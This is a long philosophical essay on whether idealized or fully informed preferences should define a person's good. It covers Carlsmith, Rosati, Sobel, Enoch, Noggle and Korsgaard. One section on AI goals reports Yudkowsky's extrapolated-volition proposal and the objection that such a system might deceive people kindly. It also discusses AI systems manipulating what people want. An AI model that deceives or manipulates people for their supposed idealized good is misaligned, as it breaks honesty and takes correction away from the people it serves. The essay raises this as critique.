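A subjectivist may prefer to let people's own attitudes determine what their ideal selves are like. If the altruist distrusts the novel, her ideal self won't have read it. If she trusts her judgement most after talking things over with friends, her ideal self will have done that.

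But people have conflicting attitudes about procedures too. A woman may trust lists of pros and cons on some days and her first impressions on others. Telling her to choose between them by her favourite method is like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter with a vote. She would choose one if forced, but something as irrelevant as the weather might have changed her choice.

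Carlsmith also doubts that a person's views about procedure should outrank everything else they care about. If someone wants consistent values but would have to give up their loyalty to their old school to get them, they may prefer to stay a little inconsistent.

The most serious problem is that people can be wrong about procedures. A man in a religious sect may want to settle every question by asking the elders, who are lying to him. If his present view of how to think is final, he will never find this out, and his preferences already count as corrected. A subjectivist can partly answer that most people in the man's position want to follow honest elders, so he is mistaken about them in the same way Ron was mistaken about his medicine. This answer fails for someone who would want the elders' guidance even if he knew they were lying.

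### The procedure an ideal self would favour

To say that the man wouldn't trust the elders if he were more idealized, we need to know how to idealize him. If the answer is "in the way he would choose if he were idealized", it is circular, because it already assumes a way to idealize him.

If we accept the circularity and require only that the people who go through a procedure approve of it, the test is far too easy to pass. A sect that brainwashes its recruits can also teach them that the process opened their eyes. They will then endorse the brainwashing, and the test will count it as correction.

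A stricter test would require him to approve beforehand as well as afterwards, knowing what the process would do to him. This excludes the brainwashing if he would have refused it, but it also excludes the busy man's month in a monastery if he would refuse to go now. A test that protects people from every change they don't already want can't help those who would value a change only after experiencing it.

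Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with other copies checking each step. A hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten missed, and a million years might be better than a thousand. Someone making a real decision can stop when further thought isn't worth the time. But anyone who defines value as the output of an ideal procedure has to say which procedure, and each one seems open to improvement.

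### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a goal for a very powerful AI system, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

The proposal asks what people would want if they knew more and were more as they wish to be. The first condition is the same for everyone, but the second depends on each person's present attitudes, so the proposal faces both sets of problems. If a man in the sect wishes he were more obedient to the elders, his extrapolated self will be more obedient. The system would also have to settle the order in which billions of people learn things and how they influence one another as they learn.

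Recent papers on the goals of AI systems mostly accept that people's present preferences are a poor target, but doubt that extrapolation leads to one answer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, share Yudkowsky's preference for an idealized target but object that his is "volitional all the way down". His system would deceive people kindly if it concluded that idealized people would approve. They want AI to aim at competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no wish could override, and to adapt to people's differing values within those limits. They argue that these standards help with almost any goal. That is a good reason to build them in, but it doesn't show that they should prevail when a lie would better serve everyone's idealized goals.

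Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, treat Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner of their own but don't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint. They want users and communities to decide what an AI system should help them pursue. The system could still correct a conflict within one person's aims, since a user could authorize it to favour her long-term projects over her impulses. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, had gone further, rejecting the idea that people disagree only because they misunderstand what their better selves would all endorse. They think societies hold together by managing disagreements that no argument would remove.

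Kanwal and Tran don't need an endpoint either, because they focus on how AI systems change what people want. They argue that matching a system to human preferences is an incomplete goal until someone says which of a person's changing preferences count. One of their conditions is that a person should endorse what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. A brainwashed recruit would meet this condition, so they also want limits on manipulation. To set those limits, they would need to say whether something like the egoist novel manipulates its readers.

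### Hoping for agreement and tolerating vagueness

Different procedures may lead to the same preferences. Perhaps Ruth would come to prefer the farm once she had learned enough, whatever order she learned things in. Nobody knows how often this would happen, since nobody has gone through anything close to an ideal procedure. Agreement would also be weaker evidence than it seems if all the procedures shared a flaw. If every version of the altruist eventually reads the novel and becomes an egoist, their agreement doesn't show that she was wrong to be an altruist.

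It is sensible for a person who has no firm values yet to act as if all good procedures agree. If the procedures do agree, the person gains by following one, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so the person loses nothing. But the altruist already cares a great deal about other people. If the procedures disagree and she follows one that turns her into an egoist, she would lose something she now thinks worth protecting.

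Another reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Some men are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from the rest, and some preferences may likewise be clearly mistaken even if the boundary isn't sharp. Carlsmith is confident that hardly any version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did so now.

The comparison is less reassuring for harder choices. People can usually leave a borderline case of baldness undecided, but Ruth has to do something with her life. Borderline cases of baldness also differ by only a few hairs, whereas two equally ideal versions of Ruth might want completely different lives for her.

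### Greenie's ideal selves

*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) describes a woman called Greenie who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and very much wants to protect the environment. Her ideal selves have full information and coherent desires but disagree about what she should do. They include a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology, and an eco-terrorist who finds blowing up power stations fulfilling and enjoys the company of fellow terrorists.

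Horne points out that information adds options for Greenie as well as ruling out lives she only thinks she would like. She may never have thought of Morris dancing and yet be someone who would love it. A believer in objective value can exclude the life of a terrorist by appealing to reasons not to kill people, whatever Greenie wants. Subjectivists can't make that appeal, so Horne concludes that they face more indeterminacy than their opponents, although many philosophers have assumed the reverse.

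Greenie could follow her ideal selves only where they agree. None of them wants her to take a job that does nothing for the environment and bores her. If she is about to accept such a job because she believes the company's advertising, she is making a mistake, and we can say so without knowing which job she should take instead. This seems to be the best use of ideal selves, because it corrects serious errors without requiring a single answer.

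But complete agreement may be rare. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar rule for AI systems by Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. They expect that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Greenie's terrorist may object to anything peaceful she does, and that objection alone would be enough to stop her.

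She could follow the majority instead. Suppose her ideal selves fall into three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Biologist | Banker | Climate scientist |
| Two | Banker | Climate scientist | Biologist |
| Three | Climate scientist | Biologist | Banker |

Two thirds of the voters prefer biologist to banker, two thirds prefer banker to climate scientist, and two thirds prefer climate scientist to biologist. This is Condorcet's paradox. Each voter's preferences are coherent, but the majority's form a cycle like the job applicant's.

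Horne is fairly confident that some more elaborate voting rule would always produce a winner, and thinks the moderate careers might tend to do well. He mainly objects that the result would mean little to Greenie. She could never work it out, and if she learned it, she might not care, because the selves who voted for the winner could have had conflicting reasons. More than one voting rule is also reasonable, so she would again have to choose a procedure.

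### Letting Greenie choose

Greenie could follow whichever ideal self is most like her. Horne thinks this wouldn't always pick out one self, because likeness could be measured by how many of her desires she would keep, how strong they are, or how long she has had them. He also sees no reason to favour selves close to the actual Greenie, since her present desires are just psychological facts about her, and the desires are often confused.

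His own proposal is that people should do what their chosen ideal self would want them to do. This is the self they would pick if they were aware of all their ideal selves. He compares it to a trustee, who uses their own judgement to manage someone else's affairs rather than simply carrying out instructions. Greenie might pick the climate scientist because that life is familiar, or the terrorist because she feels that this is what she has been looking for all along.

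This leaves the final choice to the ordinary Greenie, whose ignorance and confusion were the reason for consulting ideal selves. Horne replies that idealization has already removed the false beliefs and contradictions from every option she is offered, so nothing stops her from choosing freely. The reply is reasonable, but it fits badly with his objection to following the closest self. If Greenie's present outlook is important enough to determine which ideal self has authority over her, it is hard to see why an ideal self's similarity to that outlook should be irrelevant.

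Greenie might also choose because of a factual mistake, such as picking the banker because she imagines bankers have long lunches and plenty of free time. Idealization was supposed to prevent such mistakes. If we correct hers by giving her an accurate understanding of every life, the chooser is no longer the ordinary Greenie, and we have to decide how to inform her and in what order. Horne also admits that his solution works only if she would respond to her ideal selves in a determinate way. If she would pick the biologist after a good night's sleep and the banker after a bad one, the answer is again indeterminate.

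Even if these problems have solutions, only part of what Greenie does is correction. She corrects a mistake when she turns down the boring job because no ideal self would want it, but not when she picks biology over banking, since banking wouldn't have been a mistake. She may still care very much which life she has, so she isn't picking at random. Carlsmith describes such choices as creating one's values rather than finding out what they already are.

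Greenie may find it hard to tell which of these she is doing. If she feels that terrorism is what she was looking for all along, she may have discovered a desire she already had. Years of frustration with peaceful campaigns would be some evidence of that. But people often feel this way about a new enthusiasm, and so does the brainwashed recruit.

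## Whether the corrected self is too different to speak for the actual person

Even if Greenie had only one fully informed self, its advice might feel to her like a stranger's. Subjectivists tie a person's good to her own desires partly to avoid this, since they think it odd to call something good for her when nothing in her responds to it.

In a 1986 passage quoted in Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Railton says that anything good for a person in itself must connect with what he would find somewhat attractive or compelling, "at least if he were rational and aware". He thought it would be "intolerably alienated" to suppose that someone's good might leave that person entirely unmoved.

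The difficulty comes from the words "rational and aware". A thing might attract Railton's idealized advisor and leave the actual person cold.

### What counts as engaging someone

Fanciullo describes a woman whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. Few people would accept a theory on which her job, family and religion were good for her. A common explanation is that nothing can be good for a person unless she values it, or would value it under better conditions. Fanciullo thinks this requirement is too strong, because babies don't value anything in the full sense, yet happiness is good for them. He proposes that something can be good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling on her part.

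On this version, something can be good for a person even if it is quite unfamiliar to him beforehand. The version also explains why an evening of theorems wouldn't benefit Shemmer's uneducated labourer, who would only be bored. But it doesn't specify how much we may change the labourer first. After ten years of studying mathematics he might enjoy the evening very much, but he could reasonably say now that it would be good for a different man.

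### Rosati's argument

Connie Rosati argued that a reasonable person might not care what her informed self wants for her. As Norlin and Shemmer report it, her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. What is good for a person must be able to engage her concern, at least when she is calm and has the information ordinarily available to her.
2. On a full information account, a thing is good for her because her informed self would want it for her. So learning this must have some pull on her, even if the thing itself doesn't yet move her.
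3. Becoming fully informed takes experiences and emotional capacities that she may lack, and gaining them may change what she cares about.
4. She can therefore accept that her informed self wants the thing and still not care, because she thinks this self isn't really her.
5. So a full information account can call something good for her that fails to engage her concern.

Norlin illustrates the third and fourth steps with someone like the obtuse man who tells his friends their faults. His informed self, who feels for the friends, may want him to stop, but that advice may carry no weight if the actual man feels nothing for them. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would like chocolate pie gives them no reason to order it.

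Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves wanted. Many probably would, but Rosati's argument requires only that some sensible people wouldn't. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, quotes Mark Johnston's view that a person can hear how his ideal self's values differ from his own and answer "So what?" without contempt for reason. Noggle adds that people with a deep commitment usually assume that any ideal observer would share it. A pacifist who hears that her informed self favours war may well conclude that something went wrong when she was informed.

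She could be right. Rosati also argued that becoming fully informed changes a person so much that nobody can be sure it won't introduce repugnant traits. A gentle nurse who had to understand every way of life from the inside might acquire some of a torturer's tastes. A believer in objective value could require the informed self to be good. A subjectivist might exclude whatever traits the nurse now finds repugnant, but that rule would also protect prejudices. For the man who grew up believing that dancing is sinful, it would rule out any informed self who danced.

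Rosati was unsure how much her argument proved. She allowed that the informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, if its standpoint answers the concerns that led someone to seek a better-informed view. This seems right, since patients take advice from doctors without supposing that the doctor is a version of them. If a tactless man wants to know why he has so few friends, a more sensitive self can tell him that people dread his remarks, and he needn't share its sensitivity to find this useful. But if he doesn't mind being alone, and only the informed self minds hurting people, its advice addresses a concern he doesn't have. The concession therefore makes the informed self's authority depend on what the actual person already cares about.

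People also care about what kind of person to be. Rosati argued that full information accounts handle this badly because they identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless man is ashamed of his tactlessness, an informed self who wants him to be kinder speaks for part of him. The reply doesn't help with a man who has no such ideal.

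### An advisor who pities the person

An informed self may also think too little of the actual one. Sobel suggested in 1994 that it might see the actual self's life as most people would see their own if an accident left them with severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead. crazy88 and a co-author explain that the informed self might be reacting to how far her life falls short of its own rather than to how good her life is. Ruth-Plus, who remembers playing at Carnegie Hall, might pity a farmer who is perfectly content.

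In the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky traces Ruth-Plus's pity for Ruth to a known inconsistency in human preferences. People typically feel a loss two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, so how good a life looks to them depends on where they start. Experimenters can use this to lead people into circular preferences. Yudkowsky argues that any procedure that made Ruth-Plus coherent would have to remove the effect anyway, and that she would then judge Ruth's life by how Ruth would experience it.

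But the effect doesn't by itself explain why Ruth-Plus would recommend death. Suppose her own life is worth 100, Ruth's is worth 60 and death is worth 0. If losses count two and a half times as much as gains, Ruth's life feels to her like a loss of 100 and death like a loss of 250, so she would still advise Ruth to live. She would recommend death only if she didn't count it as a loss, or if she thought a life like Ruth's was not worth having.

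Railton's later test is what Ruth-Plus would want if she had to live the rest of Ruth's life. Considering this would remind her that Ruth doesn't miss Carnegie Hall, but it may not change her mind. Some people say they would rather die than live with dementia, even if they would be cheerful, and Ruth-Plus could feel the same way about becoming Ruth.

Another commenter thinks Ruth-Plus would instead want to raise Ruth to her own level, since whatever produced Ruth-Plus could be repeated. That wish is kinder, but Ruth-Plus would still be treating Ruth's life as something to escape, when Ruth may only have wanted advice on a practical question, such as whether to buy more sheep.

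### A self the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith suspects that a fully informed version of himself would need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this galactic self showing him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines. It tells him that this is something like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. It also says that the pattern probably isn't conscious, and that it can't explain the appeal to him as he is now. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but the galactic self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

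Carlsmith would agree with the galactic self if he became it, but his agreement would be no better evidence than the brainwashed recruit's approval of the sect. On a full information account, the galactic self's preference makes the light better for him, so there is nothing more to find out. Carlsmith doubts that the galactic self has this authority. He points out that it would be strange, when deciding whether to put down a dog, to consult a galaxy-sized mind that had once been the dog.

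Carlsmith's failure to understand the light is weak evidence against it. A four-year-old can't see why she will one day prefer long novels to cartoons, but that doesn't make the later preference a mistake. Still, an adult can tell her that novels have good stories in them, and she already likes stories. The galactic self can say much less to connect the light with what Carlsmith already wants. If he wants there to be happy creatures, a pattern that probably feels nothing doesn't give him that, however much a larger mind admires it. By the standard in Rosati's concession, he can choose the puppies.

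### Butter pecan and local restaurants

Sobel later defended informed desires against the charge that they are alien, in reply to David Enoch. Enoch had argued that Railton's requirement concerns what engages a person as he actually is. Sobel reads it as requiring only that the person's own motives would respond to a more accurate picture of his options. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits him even if he has never tried it and doesn't want any. Parents rely on the same idea when they tell a child to try something because she might like it. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and Sobel thinks someone would be very odd to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be alien.

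The examples show that a good can be unfamiliar without being alien. They are convincing partly because the traveller already wants a good meal and asks people whose tastes she expects to be like hers. Coming to like ice cream also leaves the rest of her character unchanged. The galactic self meets none of these conditions, and its preferences are too unlike the actual person's to guide her.

People who try heroin may want more of it too. Yudkowsky writes that if he were an addict he would think heroin a great idea, but that he doesn't want this counted as a reason to give him any. Most people can explain the difference between heroin and butter pecan by what addiction would do to their health, work and friends. Carlsmith's bliss machine is a harder case, because people who spend time in it come to regard this as the highest good, and we can suppose that it does them no other harm. For a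 woman who now cares most about her children and her research, the machine is like the egoist novel, because she would approve of it only afterwards. Her informed self has to know how strongly she would want to go back, but that doesn't mean it has to want her to go back.

### Cats, creeds and new characters

Noggle tries to say how far correction can go before it stops being about the same person's good. He pictures a mind as a web with a few commitments near the centre, such as honesty, a political cause or raising a family. More specific wants lie further out and depend on them. A change preserves a person's integrity, in his sense, if it keeps the central concerns that make her who she is. He would correct the outer wants and leave the central ones alone, so that what she wants from day to day serves what she cares about most.

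Small corrections pass this test easily. In Noggle's examples, Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly thinks she is allergic, and Dave, who is lonely, has never thought of getting one. If they knew the facts, they would want cats and otherwise be much the same. A music lover who needs some training before she can enjoy opera changes a little more, but the training serves a love of music she already has.

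Conversions are more difficult. Rosati described a man, whom Noggle calls Randy, who has organized his life around Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness. He is puzzled that his family and others find him rude and dogmatic, and he would like to be less isolated. An informed Randy might give up the creed and have friends. The actual Randy would see this informed self as a traitor, but one who has something he badly wants. If friendship is also one of Randy's central concerns, Noggle thinks, he can use it to question the creed without stepping outside his own concerns. But he would then be asking partly what kind of person to be. Noggle compares this to asking which game to play, whereas asking about a person's well-being is like asking for a good move in the game she is already playing.

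Noggle's limit can protect commitments that should be open to correction. The nun's devotion to God is as central to her as any commitment could be, but it depends on her belief that God exists. If there is no God, she will hardly say that this fact matters only to some other woman's good, because she wanted to please someone real. Correcting her belief may change her more than conversion would change Randy, but the reason to correct it comes from her own deepest aim.

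Asking whether a person would recognize her corrected self as herself is less useful than it seems. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* describes Kevin Tobia's findings that people may judge someone to be the same person after a very large change for the better, but doubt it after a smaller change for the worse. If Randy judges his own case this way, he will think the informed Randy is someone else while he still believes in selfishness, and will think the informed Randy is himself once he no longer believes in it. His judgment would then depend on whether he approves of the change, so he couldn't use it to decide whether to approve.

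The most extreme cases are total transformations. Noggle can imagine a series of events that would turn him into a neo-Nazi, but he can't identify with that man, who opposes nearly everything he cares about. Sharing one desire with him wouldn't be enough. Someone who hopes for a minor political career could have one by becoming an extreme racist and rising through the Ku Klux Klan, and Noggle finds it intolerable to conclude that this would make his life go better. Rosati's concession therefore needs to be tightened to require that advice address a concern the person already has without destroying most of the others.

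### Justified advice and small steps

One possible limit is Shemmer's condition that the informed self must be able to justify its advice to the actual person or to someone he has good reason to trust. The galactic self fails, because it admits it can't explain the light to Carlsmith, and nobody he could trust understands it either. Randy's informed self passes if it talks about friendship. But the condition excludes some changes people would be glad of, such as the busy man's month in a monastery.

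He might get there by stages. If he has to endorse only the next step, he can refuse the month but still agree, out of curiosity, to spend an afternoon at the monastery. If he likes it, he may go back for a weekend. He could eventually choose the month without anyone having overruled him, even though he would have rejected the whole plan at the start.

Small steps can also carry people a long way from where they began, as when a sect starts recruiting someone with a free dinner. Suppose a woman loses a tenth of her remaining original concerns at each step and never regains them. After twenty steps she has about an eighth of them left. Her original self endorsed the first step, but increasingly different selves endorsed the later ones.

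Requiring people to approve in advance the self they would become would protect her from the sect, but it would also keep the busy man out of the monastery. He needs this protection less than she does, because after one afternoon he can go home with nearly all his old concerns and decide whether to return, a trial that isn't possible for someone considering becoming a galaxy.

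## Why corrected preferences should count for more than actual ones

After his afternoon at the monastery, the busy man wants to go back and no longer wants to spend his Saturdays at the office. If things are valuable only because people want them, his old wish to work seems as good a source of value as his new one. Most subjectivists say the new wish should count for more because he now knows what the silence is like. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles them to say so.

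### A watch that sets the time

Enoch compared desires with a watch. As Sobel reports it, the argument goes roughly like this.

1. People have good reason to charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. A watch in good order is more likely to show the right time.
2. If the time were whatever the watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and this reason for charging the battery would disappear.
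3. Subjectivists think that a person's desires make things good for her, as the imaginary watch makes it a certain time.
4. So subjectivists can't prefer informed desires on the ground that they are better at detecting what is good for her.
5. Unless they have some other ground, their preference for informed desires is arbitrary.

A subjectivist might answer that only a watch with a charged battery determines what time it is, so other watches can be wrong. But this doesn't answer Enoch's question of why she chose that watch to determine the time.

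The argument leaves subjectivists with two unappealing options. They can say that informed desires are only evidence of what is good for people, and give up subjectivism. Or they can go back to actual desires, and accept that marrying her high school sweetheart is good for a woman who wants to, however unhappy the couple will be. Enoch suspects that subjectivists start with actual desires and add information only to avoid results like this.

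### Rationales that Enoch rejects

Enoch argues that getting rid of such results isn't reason enough to correct preferences. Even if informed desires always gave the right answers about what is good for people, many different theories could in principle do the same, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Sobel doubts that philosophers turned to informed desires to get the answers they wanted. Hardly anyone can tell what a fully informed person would want, so someone who wanted a theory to confirm what they already believed would be foolish to choose this one. That is a fair point about philosophers' motives, but it doesn't give the further reason Enoch asks for.

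David Lewis had appealed instead to what people already do. A couple unsure about moving to the coast may rent a cottage there for a wet week, and they will trust what they want afterwards more than what they wanted before. A theory that gives authority to informed desires may simply describe this practice. Enoch thinks people behave this way because they believe, perhaps without noticing, that some lives are better than others in themselves and that a closer look will help them see which. The belief may be false, but if it explains the practice, people treat their informed desires as evidence of value and not as its source.

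Enoch's explanation is less convincing for matters of taste. Few people think that pistachio ice cream is better than lemon regardless of what anyone likes, but people still ask to try a spoonful before they buy a tub.

Enoch allows one exception, for philosophers who openly revise the concept of value. They can agree that people ordinarily assume something false when they talk about value, drop that assumption, and keep the habit of trusting informed desires because it is worth keeping. Brandt did something like this when he offered "rationally desired" as a replacement for "good". Sobel points out that Lewis, Williams and Railton also presented their theories in this spirit, so the exception covers many of the people Enoch was criticizing.

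Anyone who rejects objective value already thinks that much ordinary talk about value needs revising, so they can offer their account as a revision of the concept "good" and avoid the charge of misdescribing what people mean. But someone else could revise the concept arbitrarily, so that "good" meant whatever a person wanted in the morning. They still have to explain why a revision based on informed desires is better.

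### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel's own answer is that informed desires do respond to something independent of them, namely what the option would be like. Whether February on a hill farm is lonely doesn't depend on whether Ruth wants to be there. Information corrects her picture of the farm, so that she wants, or doesn't want, the farm as it is rather than as she had imagined it. Sidgwick called an accurate picture of this kind a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

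In a baking competition where the winner is whichever cake the judge likes best, there is no best cake for her to detect. But if a steward mixes up the plates, the organizers have a good reason to make her taste again, because she has given her opinion of the wrong cake. They can correct the mix-up without any view about which cake should win. Sobel makes the same point with his ice cream tests. Even if the designers don't know what flavour is in each tub, they can still improve the test, and they can't be steering the taster towards an answer.

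Sobel accepts that in the ordinary sense people do desire things they are misinformed about. The woman does want to marry her sweetheart. But her desire isn't a response to what he is actually like, which may be what she means if she says years later that she never really wanted him.

Whether Ruth's picture matches the farm is a matter of fact, but it is less obviously a matter of fact that a desire based on an accurate picture should count for more. Sobel thinks subjectivism itself implies that it should. If a thing is good for someone because she wants it, we have to make sure that thing is what she wants. This seems a good reply to Enoch's charge that subjectivists have borrowed a standard from their opponents. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

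### Means and ends

Sobel's reply isn't needed when the mistake is about means. The man with the bottle of petrol wants gin, so his own desire explains why the contents of the bottle matter. Hubin accepts corrections of this kind, although he would not correct intrinsic desires. One could object that Sobel's ice cream taster is in the same position, since she wanted an enjoyable flavour all along and only needed to find out which one it was. Sobel replies that Enoch, at least, can't make this objection, because Enoch thinks a theory that favours intrinsic desires over others also needs a special defence.

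The reply is harder to defend when someone wants the wrong thing for its own sake. Suppose a man has always wanted to live in Venice, which he imagines as quiet and uncrowded. He moves there in July and wants to leave by the end of August. He may not have wanted Venice as a means to quiet or to anything else. Sobel can say that the man wanted the city only as he falsely imagined it. This seems right, and it doesn't require Venice to be objectively worse than he thought.

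Before his visit, the busy man had no desire for silence at all. If he was indifferent because he pictured bored monks staring at a wall, a more accurate picture can correct him. But he may never have thought about silence, so he had no false picture to correct. Sobel's reply shows that the desire he would have after a month of silence would be for silence as it is. It doesn't show why this hypothetical desire should count for more than his actual indifference. A subjectivist can add that an accurate response to a thing outranks no response, and many people will agree, but this goes beyond the idea that things are good for a person because he wants them.

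It is also unclear which facts make up the thing as it is. Sobel doesn't think people need every truth about an option, only enough for an accurate sense of what it would be like. This helps with Hubin's dinner of tripe. The diner knows how it tastes, so it may not matter that he would lose his appetite if he kept thinking about the cow's stomach. But life with a robot puppy could feel exactly like life with a real one, and Alfred would still say that he had missed the most important fact about Doggo. Sobel asks for an accurate understanding of an option, "phenomenological and otherwise", which includes the robot's lack of feelings but also seems to include the fact that tripe is cow's stomach.

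The two cases seem to differ because Alfred cares whether his puppy feels anything, while the diner doesn't care which part of the cow he is eating. If so, whether a picture is accurate enough depends partly on what the person already cares about.

### What information causes

In 1995 Don Loeb argued that full-information theories can't explain why informed desires are an improvement, because they describe only what information would cause a person to want. A blow to the head can also change what a person wants, but nobody thinks the new desires have more authority than the old ones.

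Sobel can answer that information changes Ruth's desires by improving her picture of the farm, while the blow changes them without improving it. But information could also work like a blow, as in Hubin's case, where full knowledge upsets the chemistry of the brain. If learning everything about hill farming gave Ruth a craving to eat gravel, her picture of the farm would be perfect, but the craving would have nothing to do with that picture.

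So a desire has to respond to what the person has learned, not merely come after it. The man who leaves Venice because of the crowds is clearly responding to Venice, while Ruth's craving is clearly not a response to anything about farming. Brandt's honest official is harder to classify, because the house by the sea that tempts her to take a bribe really is as lovely as she imagines. Calling her desire for the bribe a distortion probably relies on a view about which responses make sense, which is hard to defend without appealing to her other desires or to an objective value.

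Sobel also mentions a defence that is closer to Hume. If reason can judge only what is true or false, it can do nothing more to improve a desire once the person has all the facts. Someone who forms her desires with all the facts is more rational, so preferring her desires hardly seems arbitrary. Sobel sets this defence aside because Williams and Lewis never required people to know everything. Lillehammer objects that the defence depends on the idea of being more rational, which is itself a standard for judging people. The defence is therefore little use to anyone who doubts that there are such standards.

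### An interest in the truth

Williams had to explain why sound deliberation requires correct facts but doesn't require prudence or morality. He answered that every rational deliberator already has a general interest in having correct information and reasoning correctly. If so, an adviser who corrects Owen Wingrave's beliefs serves one of Owen's own motives, whereas an adviser who adds a concern for family honour may not.

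Sobel makes two criticisms of this argument. First, Williams insisted that philosophers who build morality into rational deliberation must argue for it, but he gave no argument that everyone who deliberates has an interest in the truth. Perhaps one could argue that belief by its nature aims at truth. Second, even if everyone did have this interest, it would only give each person a reason to become informed, and wouldn't make being informed part of sound deliberation. Similarly, if every rational person preferred great paintings to cheap copies, we wouldn't conclude that people deliberate soundly only when standing in front of a great painting.

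The criticisms seem right, but a more modest version of Williams's idea survives them. Almost everyone wants true beliefs about some things, because most aims are easier to achieve with them. Ron wants his informed choice of drug to prevail over his present one because he wants to get well. This answers Enoch without appealing to objective value, but only for people who have such an aim. It also gives less support when information would change the aims themselves. And some people have good reasons not to want the truth. A woman whose father died of an incurable inherited disease may refuse to be tested for it because she thinks knowing would spoil the years she has.

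Connie Rosati requires that an informed self's wishes matter to the actual person, a view she calls "two-tier internalism". Sobel doesn't accept this requirement, but he finds it more plausible than Williams's argument. On this view, if the woman, thinking calmly, wouldn't care what a version of herself who knew the test result would want, then that version has no authority over her. Most people do want to know what they would choose if better informed, and for them the proposal gives informed desires authority that comes from their own concerns. But it gives no grounds for saying that those who don't care are making a mistake.

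### The case for actual desires

Enoch assumes that actual desires need no special defence, because the ideas that make subjectivism attractive are about people as they are. Sobel replies that Enoch's starting point would give authority to every actual desire, including those the person herself rejects. A smoker disgusted by her craving may feel more alienated from it than from the love of hill walking she would have if she tried it. Subjectivists who want to avoid alienation have to choose among actual desires as well, and they need a reason for their choice.

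The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides of this dispute have overlooked how many roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

The smoker illustrates how two such roles might differ. A theorist could ask what she would want if she knew everything about tobacco, and put those desires in place of her own. Or he could ask what she values now, given that her craving and her disgust conflict and that she has never thought about some of the choices she faces. Enoch's challenge threatens the second approach much less, because a subjectivist has to know what a person values before saying what is good for her. But the second approach corrects fewer preferences. It lets the theorist tell the smoker that her craving doesn't reflect what she values, but it gives him no basis for correcting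 the busy man's preferences about silence.

### Whether anyone should take the means to their ends

An error theorist who thinks that there are no reasons of any kind will deny that corrected preferences should count for more than actual ones, and also that actual ones should count for more. Enoch's challenge doesn't affect this error theorist, who never claimed that desires make anything good. But if there are no reasons, even ordinary claims may be false, such as the claim that Ron should take drug A when he wants to recover and A is the best treatment.

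Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie, Richard Joyce and Jonas Olson allow advice that depends on a person's ends. The simplest way to do this is to treat the advice as a report, so that "Ron should take A" means that A is the best way for Ron to get what he wants. That can be true even if there are no objective requirements, just as it can be true that a certain key opens a door.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that this isn't enough. A principle can't guide people if whatever they do counts as following it. If we identify Ron's ends by what he does, and he takes drug B, then taking B must have been what he wanted most, so he can't fail to pursue his ends. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) compares a principle that can't be violated to the commands of the king in *The Little Prince*, who claims to rule the stars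 but will order a sunset only for the time listed in his almanac.

To avoid this result, a Humean has to distinguish what Ron really wants from what he is going to do. Korsgaard replies that the Humean must then hold that Ron ought to do what he really wants, even when something else tempts him. This "ought" can't come from one of Ron's desires, since it is supposed to determine which desires he should follow. So even the principle that people should take the means to their ends rests on a requirement that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Korsgaard concludes that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also some ends they are required to have.

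In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard applies this to Kant's idea that someone who wills an end must will the means. Someone who wills to be healthy sets herself to bring it about, rather than just wanting it, and only then does she have to exercise if that is the way to become healthy. The principle connecting the end to the means applies to every rational being, whatever they desire. Someone who has no reason to will the end has no reason to take the means either.

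### Reasons without a foundation

Hubin thinks it is easy to distinguish what people want from what they do. For example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she thinks her mother will eventually stop interfering, but this will never work. Her only hope is to stand up for herself, which would serve her own end even though she isn't doing it.

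He suspects that Korsgaard's deeper worry is about where reasons come from. It can be put as three claims that look plausible separately:

- An action has the support of practical reason only because it serves some end.
- An end can pass a reason on to an action only if there is a reason for the end.
- There are no reasons for a person's ultimate ends.

Together they imply that practical reason supports nothing. An error theorist could accept all three, but Hubin rejects the claim that there must be a reason for the end. He follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a law is valid if it meets the tests set by the legal system's basic rule. The basic rule is itself neither valid nor invalid, and is simply accepted by people in that society. Hart compared doubting its validity to doubting whether the standard metre bar in Paris was correct, when all measurements in metres were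 tested against that bar. On Hubin's view, Amelia's ultimate ends are likewise neither rational nor irrational, and her actions are rational or irrational in relation to them.

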